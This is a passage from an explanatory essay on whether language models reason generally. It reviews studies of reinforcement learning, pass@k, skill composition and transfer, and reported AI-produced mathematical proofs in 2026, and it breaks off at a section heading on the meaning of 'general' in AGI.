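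Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models far more freedom. The models could edit files, run code any number of times and reuse their work on later problems, but each still had only three chances to submit a solution. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%, although all six models tested had scored between 73% and 80% on a standard test of ordinary programming.

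The two best models often avoided writing code in the strange languages directly. Instead, they wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, then tested the result. In one case, a 1,884-character program that Claude wrote directly failed, and Claude then wrote a Python program that generated a working one of 24,500 characters. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 29, and Claude went from 64 to 27.

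People also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and nobody had told the models to do this. To write a program that produces correct Brainfuck code, a model still has to understand how Brainfuck works. Even without the Python method, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the problems, compared with 6% for the best attempt in the earlier study.

The results of giving the method to weaker models lend some support to Han and colleagues. Written advice based on Claude's approach did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still solved 12 Brainfuck problems. When the researchers also gave it a small library of helper code, with no solutions in it, it solved 64. Sonnet apparently lacked specific know-how and could use it once it was available. The same help raised Haiku's total only from 4 to 7.

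### Which failures faded?

By 2024, the best models could solve familiar problems even when the names and numbers were changed. Irrelevant details still caused mistakes, although fewer in o1-preview than in earlier models. In 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 largely overcame the earlier failure on unusual programming languages, mainly because they could run and correct their code. GPT-5.4 had done badly on the same problems when it couldn't do this.

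Models still had trouble with long procedures and unfamiliar chess positions in the most recent tests. Neither test fully assesses the best models, since one included only open models and the other mostly kept models at their lowest reasoning settings. GPT-5's improvement on random chess boards suggests that part of the remaining weakness comes from limited reasoning time. But GPT-5 still played badly on those boards after writing an average of about 17,000 tokens per move, so more time did not make up for the unfamiliar positions.

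## Does reinforcement learning create new procedures, and do they transfer?

The iGSM models learned from next-token prediction alone. After pretraining the strongest reasoning models of 2026, developers also trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers whether or not the solution resembles anything in the pretraining text. This might only help a model make better use of procedures it already has. If it can also create new ones, we can't reliably infer what these models can learn from the limits of next-token prediction.

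### How a model learns from checkable answers

The training needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as the final number in a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a piece of code. It doesn't need worked solutions. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the program gives each a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then gets a score:

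advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of about −0.6.

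The reward depends only on the final answer, so training also reinforces the bad steps in a lucky attempt. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the method should still favour sound reasoning on average, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts are sound, and 90% of the sound attempts and 20% of the unsound ones reach the right answer. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.55, so sound attempts usually score above average and unsound ones below.

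When every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that problem, because all the advantages are zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are the problems where the model most needs a new method. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has less than a 1% chance of including a success.

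### What a model can solve in many attempts

To find out whether reinforcement learning adds anything new, researchers often compare a trained model with its starting model using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model writes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong. With 10 attempts, one of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 126 of them miss the correct one. The estimate is therefore 1 − 126/252, or 0.5.

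Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, a model with 7 billion weights could solve 23 problems before reinforcement learning and 19 after it, all of them among the original 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

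Longer training made the difference larger. The table shows one model's scores on the 2,000 competition problems it trained on and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
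| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps of training raised scores about equally on the training problems and on new ones. The next 300 steps added 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the new ones, so most of the later gain was specific to problems the model had practised.

Yue and colleagues conclude that all the trained models' reasoning was already present in the starting models, and that reinforcement learning only made it more frequent. Their results are slightly less uniform. On MATH500, an easier test, all six versions of reinforcement learning they compared scored slightly higher than the starting model at 256 attempts. The evidence that the starting model tended to produce the same solutions as the trained models is also thin, since that analysis covered only two problems.

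### Is pass@k a fair test?

A model given enough attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the AIME problems that the models had solved least often. The starting model had produced at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

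Wen and colleagues tried to exclude correct guesses on a larger scale. They had another language model judge the reasoning in each correct solution and counted only the solutions it approved. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights stayed ahead of its starting model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even with 1,024 attempts. On easier tests, the two models differed little.

The judge was less reliable than this method requires. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each. Wen and colleagues' judge approved 90% of the originals and 92% of the altered versions. A starting model's bad solutions may contain cruder mistakes than one altered number, so this test doesn't prove that Wen and colleagues were wrong. But their result is no longer strong evidence that reinforcement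 learning taught the model to reason in ways it couldn't before.

A more basic problem is that pass@k gives full credit for a single success. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if a set share of attempts succeed, which is closer to what we expect of a procedure. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the problem in about 0.6% of attempts, yet its pass@256 will be about 79%. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the problem in about 60% of attempts. Pass@256 would rise only from 79% to nearly 100%, though the model has become about a hundred times more likely to complete the procedure on any one attempt.

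Yue and colleagues' results therefore suggest that reinforcement learning seldom enables a model to write solutions it could never have written without it. The results don't rule out that reinforcement learning turns rare, accidental successes into a usable procedure.

### Choosing between known strategies

Researchers can more easily tell whether a model selected an existing strategy or invented a new one when they know which strategies it started with. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) first trained a small Qwen model on worked examples of arithmetic modulo 11, with made-up symbols in place of the numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number.

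For example, suppose a hidden number becomes 3, modulo 11, after someone adds 3 and then 1. A solver can work backwards, subtracting 1 to get 2 and then subtracting 3 to get −1, which is 10 modulo 11. A solver can also work forwards, calling the hidden number x and solving x + 3 + 1 = 3. Either strategy can solve either kind of problem, but the one that suits the problem is much easier.

The researchers trained three versions of the model on examples that showed only forward reasoning, only backward reasoning, or a random mixture. All three got about 80% right on problems of two to five operations. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine operations, rewarding only the final answer. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% on these harder problems and the backward-only model at about 50%, but the model trained on both reached at least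 95%. It had learned to match the strategy to the problem. It also made fewer mistakes when it had picked the suitable strategy.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge. This agrees with the tic-tac-toe experiment, in which probes detected almost no new information after reinforcement learning. However, the training penalised the model for moving far from its starting behaviour, which may have made a new strategy harder to find. A result from one small model on one kind of arithmetic also can't show that reinforcement learning never produces new strategies.

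### Problems the starting model never solved

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a counterexample in Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming notation for the game and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept any robot whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

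Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help, as expected when every attempt earns zero reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and stalled, with complete solutions still below 1%. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate barely changed for about another 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100% on new puzzles as well as old ones.

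This is much harder to explain as the model producing existing solutions more often. A model that solves a given puzzle once in 1,000 tries would fail 128 times in a row about 88% of the time, but it would be very unlikely to fail on every puzzle in a large set. Still, the model may have already known the underlying idea, because programs that search text for a fixed sequence are standard in computer science and surely appeared in its training data. It may have learned how to build such a program from unfamiliar parts.

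The method also worked only under specific conditions. The researchers could replace partial credit with practice on some related puzzles but not others. Practice at recognising colour patterns led to success on the target puzzles, but practice of about the same difficulty at treating the colours as digits of a number did not. On a harder family of puzzles, even training with partial credit never produced a complete solution.

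In any experiment with a general-purpose model, a procedure that seems new may have come from the pretraining data. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 study, avoids this problem by using a small model pretrained only on known rules for rewriting strings of symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts.

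Cai and colleagues also raised the limit measured by pass@k, in five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Their method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But in each of three rounds, the models also trained on a teacher model's solutions to about 20 difficult problems. The teacher may have supplied the new methods, which reinforcement learning then made reliable. Yue and colleagues had likewise found that imitating a stronger model's solutions could extend what a model could solve.

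### Do skills combine?

A model could also acquire a new procedure by combining old ones. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to write programs that predict where a bouncing ball will be at a given time. Each training scene had one main complication, such as gravity, a moving box or several balls. Before training, the model solved some of the simplest scenes.

| Test scenes | Success after reinforcement learning |
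|---|---|
| As difficult as the training scenes | 70–85% |
| Somewhat harder | 50–75% |
| Harder again | 15–50% |
| Hardest | Under 10% |
| Unseen combinations, such as gravity with a moving box | 60–70% |
| Scenes meant to need a new kind of solution | Near zero |

The model had almost never solved the combined scenes before, so this is good evidence of composition. The last row is harder to interpret. Its scenes included balls that bounce in a perfectly repeating path, which a general simulation program should handle like any other. The failures may mean that the programs were less general than the results on the combined scenes suggest, or that these scenes were unusually sensitive to small numerical errors.

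In mathematics, combining skills worked much less well. *OMEGA* (2025), by some of the same researchers, trained models on each skill in a pair separately, then tested them on problems that needed both. Success on the separate skills was often above 69%, but the models almost always failed to combine them. Success on problems that needed a new strategy again stayed near zero. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can write one module for gravity and another for a moving box, then join them.

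*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the same problem with lists and other data structures. A single-step task might ask a model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting positions from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might add two steps to this, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

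Models trained on single steps got better at those steps but barely improved on composed tasks. Training on composed tasks improved performance on them, and these models also did about as well on single steps as models trained only on those. The difference was largest on tasks that split into branches and later merged the results. On these tasks, the scores of models trained on single steps fell to almost zero as problems grew, although the models performed the separate steps nearly perfectly.

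Composed tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate over a long chain of operations. They also require things that single steps never do, such as recalling a result from an earlier branch. This may explain the better results with bouncing balls, where the model only had to write the program and a computer did the long calculation.

The comparison between single-step and composed training is somewhat uneven. Both models trained for 30 steps of reinforcement learning, but each composed problem contained several operations, so the model trained on them had more practice per problem.

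Other results also suggest that models need practice at combining skills, and that practice with small combinations helps them with larger ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations, with the output of the first used as the input to the second, then enabled it to solve new pairs and longer chains. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of ordinary problems, joined so that the second required the answer to the first, and tested them on three-part problems. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69%, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the separate problems. This resembles the earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that models that had seen two or three writing skills combined could combine more.

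How well models learn to combine skills depends on the form of the combination as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning helped models solve problems with more numbers than they had practised on, and problems that needed arrangements they had never seen. The models learned balanced arrangements such as (2 + 4) × (9 − 5) before deeply nested ones, and had lasting trouble when the nesting was on the right, as in 3 × (20 − (5 + 7)). A fully general procedure would handle both expressions equally well, since they use the same operations.

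What a model gains from reinforcement learning also depends on its earlier training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems to control every stage of training. Reinforcement learning carried a method into a new setting only if pretraining had included at least a little of that setting. With the same total computation, adding a middle stage of training on selected data before reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems. Some apparent disagreements about reinforcement learning may therefore come from differences in the starting models' earlier training.

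### Does training in one subject help in another?

A procedure for combining steps would be more general if it also worked on different material. Yuan and colleagues report that their model had some success applying what it had learned about combining string operations to a different task, as long as it already knew that task's basic operations.

He and colleagues found only small gains when the new task needed skills the model lacked. One model practised building binary search trees, which arrange numbers so that a program can find them quickly. It then had to arrange points on a plane, which requires splitting them along one dimension at a time. Practice on binary search trees helped a little, but direct training on the new task helped far more. Gains were also modest when the researchers rewrote a familiar task as a story about patients booking appointments at a clinic.

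Wen and colleagues found no transfer on one test. Their 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the model did no better than its starting version on Minerva, a collection with many physics problems and answers in other forms. The changes in subject and answer format could both have contributed.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 open models with additional reasoning training. The tests covered mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that had improved in mathematics did not improve similarly in other areas.

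These models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using different methods. Reinforcement learning improved performance in other subjects too. Training the model to imitate written solutions often made it worse at other tasks, and changed its internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. The poor transfer among existing models may therefore come partly from damage done by imitation training, and not only from a lack of skills shared between mathematics and other subjects.

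It is less clear what carried over when transfer succeeded. A model that has learned useful, fairly general habits, such as checking its work or writing more steps before answering, may do better in many subjects without having learned any mathematical procedure that applies to them. Researchers could distinguish these habits from a shared procedure by telling the untrained model to check its work, giving it the same amount of space to reason, and measuring how much of the trained model's advantage remained.

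Computer code offers another test, because many researchers suspect that it teaches models to follow steps in order. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion weights with and without code. The models trained with code scored up to 8.2% higher, in relative terms, on reasoning in ordinary language than those trained on text alone. But they also scored up to 4.2% higher on general knowledge, which is hard to attribute to better reasoning.

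Petty and colleagues found more mixed results in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024). Training on more code helped with mathematics and with turning sentences into formal expressions, but it could hurt performance on grammar and knowledge of the world. Code seems to help most when the new task also has a strict structure, so these results support some transfer but don't suggest that code improves every kind of reasoning.

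### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of about 100 models on standard benchmarks. They used principal component analysis to look for a few combined scores that account for most of the variation between models. One combined score accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together accounted for about 97%.

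The main component isn't necessarily general reasoning, because scores can rise together even when the abilities behind them are unrelated. Psychologists have debated a similar pattern in human test scores since Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence in 1904.

Suppose three models only memorise. The first was trained on a tenth of both an encyclopedia and a French dictionary, the second was trained on half of each, and the third on nine-tenths of each. They score 10%, 50% and 90% on a test of capital cities, and the same on a test of French vocabulary. The two sets of scores match perfectly, and one factor explains all the variation. But memorising that Canberra is the capital of Australia does not help a model translate "fromage". The scores rise together because the models trained on more of the encyclopedia were also trained on more of the dictionary.

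Real models differ in much the same way. Developers with more computing power usually train larger models on more text, and those who select their data carefully tend to improve it for many subjects at once. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, the main component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training. We would expect this if scale drives much of the correlation, although larger models might also have better general reasoning.

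The number of factors also depends on the tests and models. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text fitted the results better than a single ability. Even the reasoning factor could consist of several procedures that improve together with scale.

Comparing models of the same size, trained on the same amount of equally good text, would remove some of these influences. A more direct test is to train a model on one task and see which others improve, as Huan and colleagues did with Qwen3-14B. If one skill explained most of the scores, improving it in mathematics should have raised almost all of them, however the model had learned it. In their experiments, the benefit to other tasks depended heavily on the training method.

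## What do new proofs and unfamiliar puzzles show?

Benchmark problems have known answers, so a model may have seen those answers, or something close to them, in training. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open questions in mathematics and computer science. Because no one had answered these questions before, the systems could not simply have copied the proofs from their training data.

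The proofs are strong evidence that the systems do more than recall stored answers. We would need more evidence to show that the systems have procedures they can reuse on other problems, and still more to show that next-token prediction alone supplied those procedures. Ye and colleagues' suggestion about the "G in AGI" concerned next-token prediction, the only training their models had.

### Refuting a hypothesis that researchers relied on

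One of the results concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true at once. Each condition has up to three parts, as in "x or y or not z", and every variable is either true or false. Trying every combination of n variables takes about 2^n steps. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the best known algorithm in August 2026 took about 1.307^n steps. For 100 variables, that is about 425 billion steps, compared with more than 10^30 for trying every combination.

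In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which there is some number c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps. The record algorithm corresponds to a c of about 0.39. If the hypothesis is true, better algorithms could lower that figure, but not below some fixed limit greater than zero.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that goes below any such limit. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the main part of OpenAI's running time as

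2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

where the O allows for a constant multiplier. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n it falls below cn, however small c is.

A model that only repeated the prevailing view would have treated ETH as true. Hundreds if not thousands of results depend on it, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026). The models also probably didn't find a refutation someone had already published, because complexity theorists would have noticed one.

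Both companies provided proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones. A computer can't check that the statement in Lean expresses the intended result, so in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined OpenAI's statement. He found that it does, with a slightly weaker bound.

The refutation is narrower than it may sound. Brunner and colleagues show that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 is consistent with the new algorithms and preserves many of the old results with slightly smaller exponents. Fortnow points out that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. Szeider calculates that on any input that fits in a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination.

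### Old parts in a new arrangement

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude research model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens in the process, about as much text as 140 novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

The algorithm turns 3-SAT into a sum over a network. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a paper written with the help of Claude models, explains how. Every pair of nodes shares a string of bits, and each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of the strings it shares. The task is to multiply the matching entries from all the tables for every possible choice of strings, then add up the products.

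A network with three nodes and one bit per connection can represent the conditions "x or y", "y or z" and "z or x". Each node's table has a 1 where its condition holds and a 0 where it fails. The product of the three entries is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise, so the sum of these products counts the solutions. There are four, because at least two of the three variables must be true.

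The direct method adds eight products. Matrix multiplication gives the same answer. Each table becomes a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the product of the three matrices has rows (1, 2) and (2, 3). Adding the numbers on its diagonal gives 1 + 3 = 4.

Larger networks require extra steps. The algorithm first gives each node its own copy of every string it shares and adds tests to check that the copies match. It rewrites groups of these tests as a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs, and calculates each term in whichever order takes the least computation for that term. Then it merges groups of nodes and repeats the process.

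Many of the parts are old:

- **Fast matrix multiplication** goes back to Volker Strassen's work in the late 1960s.
- **The eight-square identity**, which helps with the rewriting, is about two centuries old. It turns the product of two sums of eight squares into another sum of eight squares. The version with two squares is easier to check: (1² + 2²) × (3² + 4²) = 5² + 10².
- **Sparsification** replaces a formula that has too many conditions with a collection of formulas that have fewer. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed ETH, helped to develop it.

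The speed comes from repeating the merging step. Each level squares the number of nodes and divides the exponent of the running time, measured per bit, by √2. Starting from 16 nodes, four levels give about 18 billion billion nodes and a quarter of the original exponent. The logarithm of the number of nodes doubles at each level, so the exponent is inversely proportional to the square root of that logarithm, which is why √log n appears in the running time.

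Majdoddin also asked whether the method was new or an older one in a different form. He compared it with two older families of methods on a network of four nodes, where each connection can carry N different strings. Adding up every product takes about N^6 steps, and every method in the older families needs at least N^4. The new method takes about N^3.93, if two recent results on matrix multiplication hold. It offers no advantage with three nodes. The gain is small, but it shows that the new method can do something the older families cannot.

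Researchers soon found simpler refutations. Fortnow recommends one by Ryan O'Donnell, which appeared within days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof they call elementary. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and proofs. An elementary proof suggests that people could have refuted the hypothesis with existing ideas, but nobody had done so in 27 years.

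This composition is much more demanding than in the Skill-Mix tests, where a model only had to fit several skills into a few sentences. Here the parts have to work together through a long argument, and one invalid step could ruin the result.

### An unfamiliar code

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may contain a more original part. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard approximation method is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

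A code in this field is a way of writing an answer with enough repetition that a checker can detect mistakes by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz would have expected the long code or the short code, but she recognised neither in the paper. She also found many of the citations irrelevant and had to ask an AI model to explain parts of the paper.

Her opinion carries weight because few people know the earlier attempts as well as she does. But she gave it the night OpenAI released the proof, when almost no one had understood it, and she or others may later find familiar ideas in the construction. Checking the proof in Lean can show that it is valid, but not whether the code is new.

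Another OpenAI result surprised experts because it proved a limit on all possible algorithms. In November, the company's AI showed that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. With the best possible methods, doubling the dimensions of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in school. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected a proof that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. A system can discover a fast algorithm by trying candidates until one works, but to prove that nothing faster exists, it needs an argument that covers every algorithm.

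Other results look more like recombination. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

### How much did people contribute?

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from a standard estimate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof also covers a more general version and takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The title pokes fun at the parrot argument. The proof counts against the claim that language models only copy,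 though Bender and Gebru's original argument was about meaning.

The proof is less useful as evidence of what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge chose the direction at least partly himself. According to his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in an easier area of mathematics and then moved to one where he might be able to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which makes it an important collaborator.

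It is also hard to say which steps were new. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Experts have, however, unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

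In biology, people disagree about how much one AI system did by itself. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his former team had shared with Claude, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

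Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more closely than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If so, this could be an independent rediscovery. But the dispute shows that someone involved may already know an unpublished result, and that results described as "found by AI" can involve very different amounts of human direction.

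A search can also set a record without a new method. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. That technique was probably in the training text, although the new curves weren't. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow without limit, and no list of examples with larger ranks could settle that by itself.

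### A lucky success or a reliable method?

One new proof shows that a system can go beyond stored answers, but not how often. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), reports that OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems, and that its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. If all 372 were among those problems, the AI was given more than 3,700.

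Solving a tenth of such hard problems is far beyond what any one mathematician could do. The solved problems also range over many parts of mathematics and computer science, which would be hard to explain if the system had only a few narrow tricks. But OpenAI counts a problem as solved after one success, as pass@k does, so its figure doesn't measure how reliably the system would solve the same problems again, or others like them.

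Tests on unpublished problems measure this better. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several of its answers had first been marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions.

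A model that relied on memorised solutions could hardly have done this. With only 50 problems, the true success rate could be as low as about 89%, but even that would suggest the model has methods it can reuse. The problems were well defined, though, so someone had already decided what to calculate. The score also covers only final answers, and Puduppully and colleagues found that a small model could reach right answers through invalid steps. Such lucky mistakes are much less likely when the answer is a complicated formula than when it is a number from 0 to 22.

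Puzzles can test whether a model learns a new rule from a few examples while relying less on subject knowledge. In ARC-AGI, a test by the AI researcher François Chollet, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The second version keeps this format but uses harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules. The third replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal.

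In the best-known result on the first version, from December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit, using six attempts per puzzle, and 87.5% using 1,024. Chollet considered this a real advance in adapting to new tasks, but he didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. OpenAI had also trained o3 on many of the public practice puzzles. The scores are a poor guide to current models, but they show how much a result on unfamiliar puzzles can depend on the number of attempts.

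### Choosing which research is worth doing

Models seem to be much worse at judging research than at solving problems someone has already posed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

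Even the 60% is weak evidence of any ability. It amounts to about 55 correct choices out of 92, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The chance that at least one of several models would do so by luck is higher.

Judging by the human figure, experts disagree too, so some of the pairs may have no clear right answer. But the models' improvement in mathematics and physics does not seem to have made them similarly better at choosing research, possibly because a computer can check a proof and reward it, while the value of a research proposal may not become clear for years. If so, the models reason best in areas where success could be measured during training.

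### Did next-token prediction do this alone?

The new proofs do not show that pretraining alone produced the models' reasoning skill. As the last section explained, developers also train their strongest reasoning models by reinforcement learning, and mathematics suits that training unusually well. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published enough about its internal model to separate the effects of the two.

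The systems could also use far more tokens than a model that answers in one go. The 14 million tokens used to find the 3-SAT algorithm may have included many failed ideas as well as the one that worked. A method that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000. Someone who sees only the successful attempt could easily overestimate the model's reliability.

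A tool such as Lean can help a model that makes frequent mistakes complete long arguments. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof without an error is practically zero. Now suppose Lean checks every step and the model can try each one up to ten times. If the attempts are independent, its chance of failing anywhere falls to about one in ten million. This may help explain why some models lose their place in lists of 95 arithmetic steps, while the same technology has produced 17.4 million lines of valid proof. Lean can't choose the steps, so the model or a person still has to find a route to the result.

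Next-token prediction may still have contributed a lot. The model's pretraining text probably included sparsification and the eight-square identity, and reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to build on, as the Manufactoria experiment showed. Most plausibly, pretraining supplied much of the knowledge and many partial methods, and later training and search made them more reliable and combined them in new ways. How much each stage contributed is unknown.

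Developers could find out more by giving a base model the same problems, tools and number of attempts as the finished system. If the base model also found new proofs, they could attribute much more of the ability to next-token prediction. If it failed, they could train it with reinforcement learning only on subjects other than mathematics, to see whether the missing ability was specific to mathematics.

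## What does "general" mean in AGI, and which meaning does the evidence support?

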